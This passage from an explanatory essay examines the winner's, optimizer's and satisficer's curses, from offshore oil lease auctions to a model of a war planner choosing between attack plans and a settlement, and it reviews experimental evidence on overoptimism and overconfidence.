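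In areas where nobody had drilled before, average profits were negative on tracts that drew seven or more bidders. Kagel and Levin's larger groups also lost money, so the companies may have made the same mistake. But a company does not know how many rivals it will have when it bids. Most tracts drew fewer than six bids, and a company that had allowed correctly for the usual number would still have bid too much on tracts that drew more.

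Hendricks and Porter's *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* (1988) gives better evidence that companies adjust. It covers 144 tracts, each next to a tract where a company had already found oil or gas. That company, the neighbor, had its own drilling results, while outsiders had only seismic surveys and whatever they could observe of the neighbor's production. An outsider is in much the same position as Company A, because it is most likely to win when the neighbor knows the tract is poor.

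Outsiders would have lost money overall if they had ignored this, but they roughly broke even. They lost money on tracts where no neighbor bid and profited on tracts where they outbid a neighbor. Neighbors won most of the profitable tracts. Hendricks and Porter's model predicts this result if outsiders understand their disadvantage and bid cautiously. Staying away altogether would not have been rational, because neighbors could then have bought every good tract at the minimum price, and an outsider could have profited by offering slightly more. At least one outsider bid in 69 percent of the auctions. Companies therefore seem able to allow for the curse when they know which rivals are better informed.

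Fear of the curse may lead some companies not to bid at all. *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* shows that this can happen when the prize has a common value, and finds that bids for offshore leases fit that assumption. Whatever the reason, few companies now compete for the same block. A Gulf lease sale in December 2025 drew 219 bids for 181 blocks, and the next drew 38 bids for 25, according to gCaptain. A company that wins unopposed can still suffer the curse, since others may have studied the block and decided it was not worth a bid.

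### One prize or many options

The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse both come from taking the highest of several noisy estimates. *Decision System Engineering* treats them as two uses of one rule. An analyst choosing an investment estimates the value of several options, while companies bidding for a tract each estimate the value of the same tract. If errors follow a bell curve, the highest of three bidders' estimates is 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, the same as for an analyst with three equally good options.

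Selecting the highest estimate can also put accurate estimates at a disadvantage. If ten bidders each bid their estimate, one who knows the exact value will win only if the other nine all underestimate it, which happens about once in 500 auctions. On a list of ten equally good options, one with an accurate estimate would rank first just as rarely.

The analyst can see all the estimates, including whether the top one is far above the rest, but a bidder sees only its own. It has to work out what winning would mean from the number of rivals, what they know and how they bid. If Shell starts bidding further below its estimates, its rivals learn something different from beating it.

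The two mistakes also have different consequences. If her estimates are equally reliable, an analyst who ignores the optimizer's curse still picks the right option, and is worse off only if she gives up something better for it, such as keeping the money. A bidder that ignores the winner's curse pays directly for its error, because it offers more when its estimate is higher. Adding an eleventh option may also give the analyst a better choice, but the amount of oil under the tract is the same however many bidders there are.

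An oil company can suffer from both curses in the same sale. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau report that the average sale in undrilled areas involved 132 tracts. A company that bid only on the tracts its geologists rated highest would probably have overestimated their value even if it had no rivals. If it lowered its bids to account only for the number of rivals, the reduction would be too small.

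## One planner, many plans of attack and one settlement

Picking the investment with the highest estimate from a list of worthless ones harms an analyst only if she could have kept her money. A planner deciding on war has a similar alternative, the settlement, and gives it up by attacking. Overestimating a plan can therefore leave the planner worse off as well as disappointed.

A simple model illustrates how often this might happen. Its numbers keep the arithmetic easy, and its percentages are not estimates of how often real states attack. Smith and Winkler wrote about business decisions, so applying their result to war is an inference.

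Suppose the settlement is worth 0 and the planner knows this. Each attack plan is truly worth −1. The staff's estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The planner attacks if the highest estimate is above 0 and settles otherwise.

For example, on the 100-point scale of the disputed province, the offer could be worth 50 and each plan 44, with errors that have a standard deviation of 6. If fighting takes 14 points off a plan's value, a plan worth 44 has a 58 percent chance of success. It will look better than the offer if the staff overestimates that chance by more than six percentage points, putting it above 64 percent.

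A plan worth −1 looks better than peace if its error is greater than +1. On a bell curve this happens 15.9 percent of the time, so each plan has an 84.1 percent chance of looking worse than peace, as it should. The planner settles only if all *k* plans look worse, so the chance of a mistaken attack is

1 − 0.841^*k*

| Number of attack plans | Chance that at least one looks better than peace | Average estimate for the chosen plan when the planner attacks |
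|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 29% | +0.55 |
| 4 | 50% | +0.59 |
| 10 | 82% | +0.71 |
| 20 | 97% | +0.90 |

Every attack in this model leaves the planner 1 worse off than settling would. The average loss rises from 0.16 with one plan to 0.82 with ten because the planner now acts on the largest of ten overestimates, even though the staff is no more careless or eager for war and each plan is as likely to be overrated as before.

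The chance of an attack rises this fast because the plans are only slightly worse than the settlement relative to the size of the errors. If each plan were worth −3, ten plans would lead to a mistaken attack only about once in 75 cases, but a thousand plans with independent errors would still do so about three times in four.

### A single plan

A planner with only one plan is in the same position as Brown's companies, which funded a project only if its estimate was high enough. The estimates that beat the settlement average +0.53, so the planner expects to gain about half a point from a war that will lose one point.

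Marks (2013) names this effect in *The Satisficer's Curse*. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, and Marks shows that an option chosen because its estimated value exceeds a positive threshold tends to be overvalued. He considers this the most general of the three curses because it requires neither rival bidders nor a list of options.

A planner who asks for only one plan and receives an honest estimate can therefore still be too optimistic about every war that follows. Asking for fewer plans makes mistaken attacks rarer, but it hardly changes the average estimate for a mistaken attack, which is +0.71 with ten plans and only slightly lower with one.

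### Plans that really differ

The model understates the value of a large staff because none of its plans is worth carrying out, whereas in reality the tenth plan may be the one that works. Suppose instead that the plans' true values also vary, on a bell curve with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so that about one plan in six is truly better than peace. The errors are the same as before.

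With one such plan, the planner attacks 24 percent of the time and loses an average of 0.02 per crisis compared with always settling. With ten plans, the planner attacks 94 percent of the time and gains an average of 0.13. The additional plans make war far more common but also make the planner better off.

The planner is still much too optimistic. When it attacks with the best-looking of the ten plans, it expects to gain 1.28 and on average gains 0.14. So disappointment after a war is weak evidence that the planner should have settled. Whether it should have settled depends on how much of the variation in the estimates comes from real differences between the plans. If the ten plans are minor variations on one bad idea, the planner has no good plan to find, and a longer list only adds more errors to choose from.

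### When fighting is harder to judge than peace

Larger errors also make a mistaken attack more likely. If the standard deviation of the errors rises from 1 to 3, a single plan worth −1 looks better than peace 37 percent of the time instead of 16. When it does, its estimated value is also higher on average, at +2.06. With ten such plans, the chance of a mistaken attack is 99 percent.

However noisy the estimate, a single bad plan has at most a one-half chance of being estimated above zero, because its true value is below zero and the estimate is as likely to fall below that value as above it. With more plans, the chance that at least one is estimated above zero can exceed one half.

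A staff often knows less about an attack than about a written offer. *The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects* finds that, under certain conditions, unbiased cost estimates for first-of-a-kind projects will appear too low once managers use them to decide which projects to build, and that the gap grows with the uncertainty about costs. Private projects of this kind overrun their estimates almost as often, and by almost as much, as defense contracts do. An attack that relies on a new weapon or an untried landing site would probably have the same problem, while a familiar kind of border skirmish would have less of it.

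An option with a noisy estimate can also be chosen over a better one. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) gives an example with 20 options in two groups of ten. In the first group, the true values vary widely, with a standard deviation of 4, and the estimates are 2 points too high on average but otherwise fairly accurate. In the second group, the true values vary little and the estimates are almost unbiased, but their errors have a standard deviation of 10. The best option is probably in the first group, but the highest estimate is much more likely to come from the second.

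Correcting the average bias in both groups lowers the true value of the chosen option by about 0.40 on average, because the accurate group loses the 2 points that had helped offset the noise in the other group's estimates. A foreign ministry that slightly oversells its peace proposals may be offsetting the noise in the army's estimates in the same way. If so, making the diplomats more honest while leaving the war plans as they were could cause more wars.

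### Equal chances and unequal disappointment

Now suppose there is one option for fighting and one for settling, and both have the same true value. The error in the estimate has a standard deviation of 3 for fighting and 1 for settling. Each option is equally likely to have the higher estimate, so the planner fights half the time, with no tilt toward war. Neither choice is a mistake, since the options are equally good.

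But the planner overestimates fighting by an average of 2.27 when it fights, and settling by only 0.25 when it settles. With *σ*(fight) and *σ*(settle) for the two standard deviations, the average overestimate of fighting when the planner fights is

0.80 × *σ*(fight)² / √(*σ*(fight)² + *σ*(settle)²)

The figure for settling has *σ*(settle)² in the numerator instead. The squares determine how much each error contributes to the difference between the estimates. When fighting comes out ahead, its average lead is 2.52, with nine tenths coming from overestimating fighting and one tenth from underestimating the settlement.

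When the planner settles, it has underestimated the value of fighting by an average of 2.27, but it never finds out because there is no war. A historian could easily conclude that such a state was eager to fight, even though it had no preference for war, because its wars would have gone far worse than it expected and its settlements only slightly worse.

Studying more wars would not solve the problem for a historian who looked only at the wars that took place. In one of their simulations, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö generated 100 decisions in which biased estimates caused 44 percent of the total disappointment and selection caused the rest. A standard regression on the chosen options attributed all of it to bias. A method that also used the estimates for the rejected options attributed 49 percent to bias, which was much closer. To apply that method to wars, the historian would need the staff's estimates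 from crises that ended peacefully and for plans that nobody carried out.

### One wrong guess behind every plan

The ten plans have had independent errors so far, which is hard to believe of plans from the same staff. All of them probably rely on one guess about the enemy's strength. As with the strategies for a single oil field, the average highest error is then only √(1 − *ρ*) times as large, where *ρ* is the correlation between any two plans' errors. For ten plans worth −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, this gives:

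| Correlation between the plans' errors | Average highest error | Chance of a mistaken attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 54% |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.00 | 16% |

With a correlation of 1, the ten plans are no more dangerous than one, because all ten have the same error. The planner still attacks by mistake 16 percent of the time, and the average estimate in those cases is again +0.53.

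The shared part of the error has a standard deviation of √*ρ*, or 0.87 when the correlation is 0.75. Writing more plans or averaging their estimates does not reduce it. If the staff badly underrates the enemy, every plan may look better than peace. The planner could take this agreement as confirmation, even though the plans agree only because they contain the same mistake. If the errors were independent, the estimates for ten bad plans would almost never all be above zero. When all ten are, either attacking is a good idea or the staff has misjudged something that affects every plan. A second estimate of the enemy's strength from a separate source would then be more useful than an eleventh plan.

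Some errors affect the estimated value of both the plan and the settlement, so they largely cancel out. In the dispute over the province, the settlement gives the planner half of the province for certain, and the plan it considered earlier offers a 62 percent chance of the whole province at a cost of 14. If the planner overvalues the province by 10 percent, the plan appears to be worth 54.2 and the settlement 55, so the planner still settles. It would have to overvalue the province by nearly 17 percent before it attacked by mistake. Overestimating the chance of winning by just over two percentage points is enough to cause the same mistake, because that error raises the apparent value of fighting and leaves the settlement unchanged.

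### Uncertain settlements and several peace proposals

The planner may also misjudge the settlement, since the other side might break it or interpret it differently. Suppose the estimate of the settlement's value has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the same as for each attack plan. The true values are still 0 for the settlement and −1 for each plan.

| Number of attack plans | Planner knows the settlement's value exactly | Planner only estimates it |
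|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 24% |
| 4 | 50% | 51% |
| 10 | 82% | 68% |

With one attack plan, uncertainty about the settlement's value makes a mistaken attack more likely. The settlement would normally have the higher estimate, and the added noise makes it more likely that the attack's estimate will exceed it. With ten plans, the highest attack estimate normally exceeds the settlement's, so the same noise makes the planner more likely to choose peace. A well-understood settlement therefore makes war more likely only when the planner has several plans to compare with it. However many plans there are, if the planner knows the settlement's value, any overestimation must be of the attacks.

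The planner could also search for better settlements. If diplomats write ten proposals, each truly worth 0 with an independent error of the same size, the chance of a mistaken attack falls from 68 percent to 11 percent. That is lower than with one attack plan and one uncertain settlement. Selection inflates the estimate for the best-looking proposal as much as the estimate for the best-looking attack, and the highest of ten estimates varies less from one crisis to another than a single estimate does, so the true difference between war and peace is easier to see. This assumes that the other side would accept any of the proposals, which is the most doubtful part of the example.

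The same arithmetic can also make a planner settle too often. If a single attack is truly worth +1 and the diplomats have ten proposals worth 0, the planner wrongly settles 68 percent of the time. Making the estimates of the peace proposals noisier has a similar effect to adding more proposals. A government that compares one familiar attack with several untested peace plans will tend to choose peace and then find it worth less than expected.

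### Attacks that the planner misses

Even with one plan and a settlement of known value, errors can prevent an attack that would have been better than peace. A plan truly worth +1 looks worse than peace 16 percent of the time if the standard deviation of the error is 1, and 37 percent of the time if it is 3. A plan truly worth −1 leads to a mistaken attack equally often.

Suppose that half of a state's opportunities to attack are worth +1 and half are worth −1, and that it has one plan for each. It attacks half the time, however large the errors in its estimates, because larger errors add as many bad wars as they remove good ones. If it has ten plans for each opportunity and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, it takes practically all the good opportunities and 82 percent of the bad ones, or about 91 percent overall.

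Noisier estimates of a single plan therefore increase the number of wars only if most attacks are worse than settling. Fearon's bargaining argument suggests that they usually are, provided the other side makes a reasonable offer. A planner who has received such an offer is more likely to err by attacking than by settling. If the offer is very poor, attacking may be the better choice, and noise will mostly lead the planner to settle by mistake.

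### Campaigns with choices still to come

A war plan usually involves a series of decisions. After the first attack, the enemy may retreat, hold its ground or bring in an ally, and the attacker then chooses what to do next. Analysts value such a plan using a decision tree, averaging over the possible events and assuming the attacker takes the best option at each choice.

In *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2007) give the example of education officials with two ways of teaching mathematics, either of which may work better in a given school district. Before running a nationwide study, the officials want to estimate the test scores they would see if every district used its better method. Their estimate will be too high if they take the obvious approach of testing both methods on a sample of students in each district, keeping the higher result and averaging those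 results over the districts.

Testing more students in each district reduces the overestimate by making the averages more precise, but adding more districts does not, because these errors do not cancel.

Rogard and colleagues also derive the size of the effect. Write Δ for half the true difference between the two options and *τ* for the standard deviation of the error in estimating Δ. The higher estimate then exceeds the true value of the better option by an average of

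2 × [*τ* × *φ*(Δ/*τ*) − Δ × (1 − Φ(Δ/*τ*))]

where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of that point. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, *τ* is 0.71. The 0.56 for two equally good options then falls to 0.20 for a true difference of 1, and to only 0.05 for a difference of 2.

These figures assume that the officials will use the better method everywhere. If they have to choose using the same noisy results, they will sometimes pick the worse one, and their disappointment will be larger. With a true difference of 1, the disappointment is 0.44 instead of 0.20.

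In a war plan, the enemy's possible responses take the place of the school districts. Suppose that the war is truly worth −0.4 whatever the enemy does and whichever operation follows, and that peace is worth 0. The staff estimates the value of each operation with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1, and then averages over equally likely enemy responses. The chance that the whole war looks better than peace depends on whether the staff has one operation ready for each response or chooses the better-looking of two:

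| Enemy responses in the tree | One operation for each | Better-looking of two for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 57% |
| 4 | 21% | 65% |
| 25 | 2% | 84% |
| 100 | less than 0.01% | 98% |

In the middle column, the errors cancel as the staff considers more responses, and the estimate settles near the true value of −0.4. In the right-hand column, the estimate settles near +0.16, because the choice between two operations adds 0.56 under every response. Considering more responses therefore makes the planner more certain of the wrong answer. If a campaign has three such stages, each with its own payoff and errors, the overestimates add up to 1.69.

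Flexibility is a real advantage when the operations differ in value, and a good planner should count it. But the staff may credit the war with flexibility when the operations appear to differ only because of errors in the estimates. A settlement can also leave room for later choices, such as renegotiating or fighting next year. If the staff works out later choices only for the war and treats the settlement as a single fixed number, the errors will inflate only the war's estimated value.

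### Planners who start from different beliefs

All these planners have noisy estimates of some true value. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, reaches a similar result by assuming instead that agents have different priors, so that they disagree about which actions are likely to succeed before they have any evidence. Each agent picks the action that seems most likely to succeed. An agent is more likely to pick an action whose chances it overestimates than one whose chances it underestimates, so agents tend to be too optimistic about the actions they choose.

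Suppose a commander can attack in four ways, each with a 50 percent chance of success. The commander's estimates of the four chances are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 30 and 70 percent. On average, the commander will give the preferred attack a 62 percent chance. The defender has four ways to resist, each with a 50 percent chance of holding the province, and estimates that vary just as much. On average, the defender will also expect a 62 percent chance of winning.

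The two sides' chances add up to 124 percent. If the province is worth 100 and war costs each side 5, each values the war at 57 and prefers it to an equal division. Both sides are too optimistic to settle, though neither has private information. If both had judged an attack and a defence that somebody else had picked at random, they would on average have valued the war at 45 and divided the province.

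Whether to call these commanders rational depends on where priors come from. Fearon's view that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same beliefs would rule the example out. Van den Steen allows people to disagree without either having reasoned badly. His assumption seems more realistic for a new type of war, since the two sides have little shared experience to bring their beliefs together. It also makes the optimism harder to remove, because a statistical correction that starts from the commander's own prior cannot fix an error in that prior.

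Defeat may not correct the commander's optimism either. Van den Steen finds that the same mechanism leads agents to credit success to their own choice of action and blame failure on outside causes. A commander who gave the attack a 62 percent chance of success will blame a loss on bad luck, such as bad weather, while a neutral observer who gave it 50 percent will find the loss less surprising. In *Skill or Luck?*, an earlier version of the argument, Van den Steen (2002) adds that these biases make it harder for agents to learn.

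More intelligence could even make the commander overconfident in a different way. According to *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents*, people who try to combine evidence correctly give too much weight to the sources whose precision they overestimate. As a result, they also tend to overestimate the precision of their final estimate, and this overconfidence tends to grow as they collect more data. A planner who believed the error in its estimates was 1 when it was 3 would see a plan scored at +2 as safe, although a plan worth −1 would score that high about one time in six.

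## Students, managers and officials who choose among uncertain options

The calculations so far assume that a planner relies on its estimates without adjusting them. A real manager who remembers past disappointments may lower the best-looking forecast before relying on it. If most people lowered their forecasts enough, the optimizer's curse would rarely mislead anyone.

Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova (2018), in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, ran four studies with students and managers, who behaved as if unaware of the optimizer's curse. In one study, people read the listing sheets of recently sold houses, chose the one they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. According to Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, these estimates were significantly too high compared with those people gave for a single house that the researchers assigned at random, which removed the effect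 of selection.

Other tasks involved job candidates' scores and the amount of money in jars. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science* reports that participants' estimates were generally unbiased when they judged options separately, but too high for the top option in a set. They overestimated the top option even when they had information that directly signaled what each option was worth.

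Tong and colleagues also tested the predictions that overoptimism increases when there are more options, when people are less certain what each one is worth, and when the true values are closer together. Smith and Winkler's calculations give a larger expected disappointment under these conditions, and the results agreed with all three predictions. General optimism would not explain the results, because someone who overrates every house by a tenth should do so whether there are three houses or ten.

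Such overoptimism can cause harm even when the choice is right. Tuck School of Business describes a manager who forecasts sales for five possible products and picks the one with the highest forecast, 58,000 units. She then plans production, financing and marketing for 58,000 units but will probably sell fewer. A planner who is right to attack could make a similar mistake by packing supplies only for the short war forecast for the top-scoring plan.

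Feiler and Tong followed this up with five experiments on new products in *From Noise to Bias* (2022). They argue that a forecast contains two kinds of noise, because market data are an imperfect guide to demand and managers read the data imperfectly. People then use their reading directly as the forecast. If each kind of noise has a standard deviation of 6 points and the two are independent, the forecast's error has a standard deviation of 8.5. When a manager has ten equally good options and picks the one with the highest forecast, the expected disappointment is 13 points. A manager who allowed only for the noise in the data would expect 9.

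People also overlook selection when someone else has done the choosing. In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) had participants invest after learning from other people's outcomes, and found strong evidence that they neglected selection. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, and milder when information was more correlated.

A planner who learns from past wars could make the same mistake. Suppose half of all opportunities to attack would succeed, and earlier leaders had intelligence that was right four times out of five. They attacked only when it was favorable, so 80 percent of their attacks succeeded. A planner who takes 80 percent as the chance of success for any new opportunity is 30 points too optimistic. If the earlier leaders had attacked at random, their success rate would have been the correct 50 percent. But 80 percent is about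 right for opportunities that look good to the planner if the planner's intelligence always agrees with what the earlier leaders' would have been.

### Estimates made before the choice

People may also raise their estimate of an option after committing to it, whether it is a house or a war, because doing so can make them feel better about the decision. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that leans toward a conclusion the person wants to reach.

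To test this explanation, Tong and colleagues also asked for estimates before the choice. Participants already overestimated the houses they later chose, which a wish to justify the choice cannot explain.

The timing still allows for some motives, since a person might take a liking to one house early and overrate it from then on. But selection produces the same pattern in people who have no favorite, so an inflated estimate alone does not show that somebody wanted a particular answer.

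Researchers may have confused cause and effect in a similar way when they studied the illusion of control, the belief that choosing something makes it more likely to turn out well. A much-cited experiment by Langer (1975) found that people were reluctant to give up lottery tickets they had chosen. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2020) points out that the tickets carried different football players, letters or symbols, so people may simply have liked the ones they picked. It concludes that the effect is rare in well-controlled experiments. When it does occur, it is because some people already believed the options differed and chose accordingly.

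### Entrepreneurs who read neutral information

Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025), in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, studied a bias that arises while a person is still deciding. They asked entrepreneurs in Korea and the United States to accept or reject a hypothetical business venture, either a laundry additive or a surface material for wooden furniture. Each entrepreneur read an introduction and then four pages about distribution, market size, production and promotion. The researchers had written and pretested these four pages to favor neither decision.

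After reading each page, the entrepreneurs rated from 1 to 9 how attractive it made the venture and estimated the chance that they would commit to the venture. A neutral page should get a 5, so if someone leaning toward accepting gave it a 7, the researchers counted a distortion of 2 in favor of the leading option.

The average distortion among the 68 entrepreneurs in the analysis was 1.43 out of a possible 4. Their average confidence in the leading option rose from 31 to 53 on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 100 (certainty), although the four pages had given them no reason to become more confident. Those who distorted the information more also tended to gain more confidence. The entrepreneurs did not notice their distortion, since their ratings of their own bias were unrelated to the distortion measured.

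Confidence rose about as much among 15 entrepreneurs who rejected the venture (from 38 to 80) as among 29 who accepted it (from 41 to 84). These increases are larger than the overall one partly because the researchers left out 24 people whose final preference was unclear, including those who ended with no confidence. Eighteen of the 24 had rejected the venture, so the evidence about rejections comes from a small and rather select group.

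The study also lacked a comparison group that read the pages without having to decide. Some entrepreneurs may have liked a page for the same reasons they liked the introduction, which would not be a bias. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because, in an earlier experiment that Boyle and colleagues cite, the distortion fell substantially when people rated each piece of information before they saw it as part of a decision.

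This bias could lead to war or to peace, because a planner who starts out leaning toward a settlement would become too confident in it. First impressions therefore matter. Of the 29 entrepreneurs who accepted, 27 were already leaning toward accepting after the introduction. If a planner hears the army's case for attacking first, neutral reports that arrive later may seem to support an attack.

Distortion probably does not explain what Tong and colleagues found. Distortion is stronger when people are more confident in the leading option, so it should be weaker when the options are hard to tell apart. But in their studies, overoptimism was stronger when the true values were close together.

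The remedies also differ. Boyle and colleagues suggest looking at all the information at once, arguing against one's own preference, or deciding with someone who prefers another option. In an earlier study of four-person groups, they found no significant distortion while members disagreed about which option was best. An adviser who favors settling could help a war cabinet in the same way. But reading every report fairly would not protect the cabinet from the optimizer's curse.

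### Changing the motive

The best evidence for wishful thinking comes from experiments that change how much people want to believe something. FernUni Schweiz's *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence* describes two. In a 2022 study, participants received information about how they ranked against others. They interpreted it optimistically if they did not expect to learn their true rank soon, but neutrally if they did. A 2024 study found that people were more optimistic about their relative performance on an intelligence test when the researchers made the result more important to their self-image. Participants who received bad news tended to play down how much the result mattered to them.

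Selection among options does not explain these differences, because the participants were judging themselves, not picking the best of several estimates. It also has trouble explaining the findings of *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022). The managers in that study competed repeatedly in a tournament at work and learned their results each time, yet they kept predicting that they would do better than they did. They also remembered their past results as better than they were, and managers with more flattering memories tended to make more optimistic predictions. Chance errors might produce one bad forecast, but they would not change what a manager remembers.

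Motives therefore affect beliefs, at least about one's own ability. Leaders judging their own army may be in a similar position. If the 2022 result applies to them, we should find them most optimistic about wars they do not expect to fight soon, and more realistic just before an attack.

### What officials get wrong

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials between 2015 and 2023. They came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners and were studying at four defense colleges. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most of the statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Some were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

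Statements that officials rated 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. When officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50 percent to everything. Officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts, though those questions may have been harder.

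A gap this large could easily start a war. The attacker loses 14 points by fighting for the whole province, so an attack with a 90 percent chance of success is worth 76, far more than the offer of 50. If such attacks succeed only 57 percent of the time, they are worth 43, less than the offer.

However, the officials answered the survey quickly, with much less at stake than in a real decision. Friedman notes that Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts were underconfident. Officials who have time to deliberate may do better than the survey suggests.

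Nobody in the survey chose among options, so the optimizer's curse cannot have inflated the estimates in the usual way. But looking only at the statements rated 90 percent also selects high estimates. Suppose that half of the statements an official rated 90 percent deserved that rating, and the other half deserved 70 percent but were overrated by chance. Only 80 percent of these statements would then be true, even if the official underrated enough others for the errors to average zero over the whole survey. Some of the gap between 90 and 57 percent could therefore come from noise that the officials did not adjust for.

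Another of Friedman's results cannot come from this kind of selection. He asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two questions should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such pairs, the sums averaged 110 percent, and 244 of them exceeded 100 percent. The averages include every answer, high or low, so random errors should cancel. Officials seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false.

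This amounts to about 5 points of bias per question. If a planner asks staff for the chance that an attack will succeed, they might say 67 percent when the true chance is 62 percent. That would make attacking look better than the offer, which requires a 64 percent chance of success. Asking for the chance of failure would instead lower the estimated chance of success. This bias differs from selection, and also from wishful thinking, because it can occur even if no one on the staff wants a war.

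Friedman suggests that this bias contributes to mutual optimism. If the attacker's staff estimates the chance that the attack will succeed and the defender's staff estimates the chance that the defense will hold, their estimates might add up to 110 percent. But both sides would prefer war to some division of the province only if the extra 10 points exceeded their combined losses from fighting. The bias could cause a war by itself if those losses were small, but at 14 points each they would total 28, so further errors would be needed.

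Simple feedback reduced the overconfidence. Before the survey, Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials spend about two minutes reading a description of the mistakes that earlier groups had made. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials, where lower is better. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.250. Nearly all the difference between the two groups came from greater caution.

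### Overconfident states in a simulation

*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) used a computer simulation to test whether overconfident states disappear, as one might expect if overconfidence leads to bad wars. The simulation had 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. Each state estimated its own strength by multiplying the true value by a fixed confidence factor, but it saw its neighbors' strength accurately. It attacked the neighbor it was most likely to beat, provided it put its chances above 50 percent. The outcome depended on true strength and chance, and the winner took a province.

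A state with a strength of 100 and a confidence factor of 1.5, for example, believes its strength is 150. It will attack a neighbor with a strength of 140, although the neighbor is more likely to win. Moderately overconfident states usually came to dominate. The researchers had expected overconfident states to die out because they fight more wars against stronger opponents. When the researchers varied the settings, the median confidence factor at the end ranged from about 1.05 to 3.09.

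Overconfident states fought more often. Many were destroyed, but a few won several wars in a row and became too large to stop. Overconfident states were also more likely to attack a weak state at the same time as another of its neighbors, which forced the victim to divide its forces. When the researchers required better odds before an attack, accurate states passed up wars they would probably have won, and overconfidence became an even greater advantage.

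The advantage of overconfidence shrank as war became more expensive. It also depended on how cautious states were. If states were willing to attack with less than an even chance of winning, the underconfident ones did better. Johnson and colleagues doubt that overconfidence still benefits states today.

The simulation can explain how overconfidence might survive, but not where it comes from, because the researchers built it in. The optimizer's curse does not arise, because the estimates of strength contain no random errors that could influence the choice of target. The confidence factor applies to a state's own strength, so it makes every neighbor look easier to beat without changing which one looks easiest. The surviving states are also a selected group. Many equally overconfident states were destroyed, so the survivors' success does not mean that a leader should want to be overconfident.

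Johnson and colleagues also cite historical research finding that states have lost between a quarter and a half of the wars they started since 1500, and most of those they started since 1945. This record is consistent with overconfidence, but it does not identify the cause. Wishful thinking, selection and a bias toward believing statements could all produce it. So could leaders who correctly judged that a risky war was better than a very poor settlement.

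### Separating selection from wishful thinking

A war game could separate the two causes if the organizers knew what each plan was worth. They could simulate each plan thousands of times and use the average result as its true value. Officers would then score the plans without seeing these results. Half of them, chosen at random, would play for the attacker and earn a bonus if the attacker won. The other half would be umpires with nothing to gain. All the officers would see the same information at the same time, to limit distortion of the kind Boyle and colleagues found, and would record their scores before anyone chose a plan.

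The organizers would compare how far the scores exceed the true value for plans drawn at random and for the highest-scoring plan of ten. Suppose that the plans are equally good, that the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 6, and that wanting to win adds 5 points to every score. The average overestimates would be:

| | Umpires | Officers who want the attack to win |
|---|---|---|
| Plan drawn at random | 0 | +5 |
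| Highest-scoring plan of ten | +9.2 | +14.2 |

The difference between the columns measures wishful thinking, and the difference between the rows measures selection. No experiment described here varied both motive and selection in a decision to fight. Tong and colleagues compared chosen options with randomly assigned ones, and the studies of self-image varied the motive.

A government cannot learn the true value of a real war plan, but it can ask a second staff, with its own intelligence and no stake in the decision, to score all ten plans again. If the only error came from choosing the plan with the highest score, that plan's score should fall by about 9 points on average, and the nine rejected plans should each gain about 1, because the first staff slightly underrated them. If the first staff also wanted a war, all ten scores should fall by a further 5. An honest mistake about the enemy's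 strength could also lower all ten, so a single crisis would not show which was the cause. Over many crises, honest mistakes would raise the second staff's scores as often as they lowered them, but if the first staff always wanted war, the second staff's scores would usually be lower.

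## Two states that each hide their strength

A second staff can catch the first staff's errors, but both are guessing at the enemy's strength, which the enemy already knows. The chance of victory is a common value, like the oil under a tract, and each government has only part of the information about it. A planner cannot see the enemy's private information but can learn something about it from whether the enemy accepts terms, agrees to fight or passes up a chance to attack, because each of these choices depends partly on that information.

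A state's inference about its enemy's strength should depend on whether one side can start the war alone. If both sides must agree to fight, a state fights only enemies that are willing, and those tend to be strong. An enemy's willingness should therefore lower the state's estimate of its chances, just as winning an auction should lower a bidder's estimate of what the prize is worth. If either side can attack alone, a state's choice matters only when the enemy holds back, and the enemy may be holding back because it is weak.

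### A war that both sides have to want

Fey and Ramsay introduce their 2007 argument with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a fee of less than 1/6. If either declines, nobody wins or pays anything.

Alice rolls a 4. Judging by her own die, she would beat three of Bob's six possible numbers and lose to two, for an average gain of 1/6, which is more than the fee. With a 3 she would expect to lose. If Bob reasons the same way, both will play only on a 4, 5 or 6. But against those numbers, Alice's 4 cannot win, and her 5 would win, tie and lose equally often, so on average she would just lose the fee. She should therefore play only on a 6. Bob can work this out too, so neither of them ever plays, even with a 6, because the other would agree to play only with a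 6 and they would tie.

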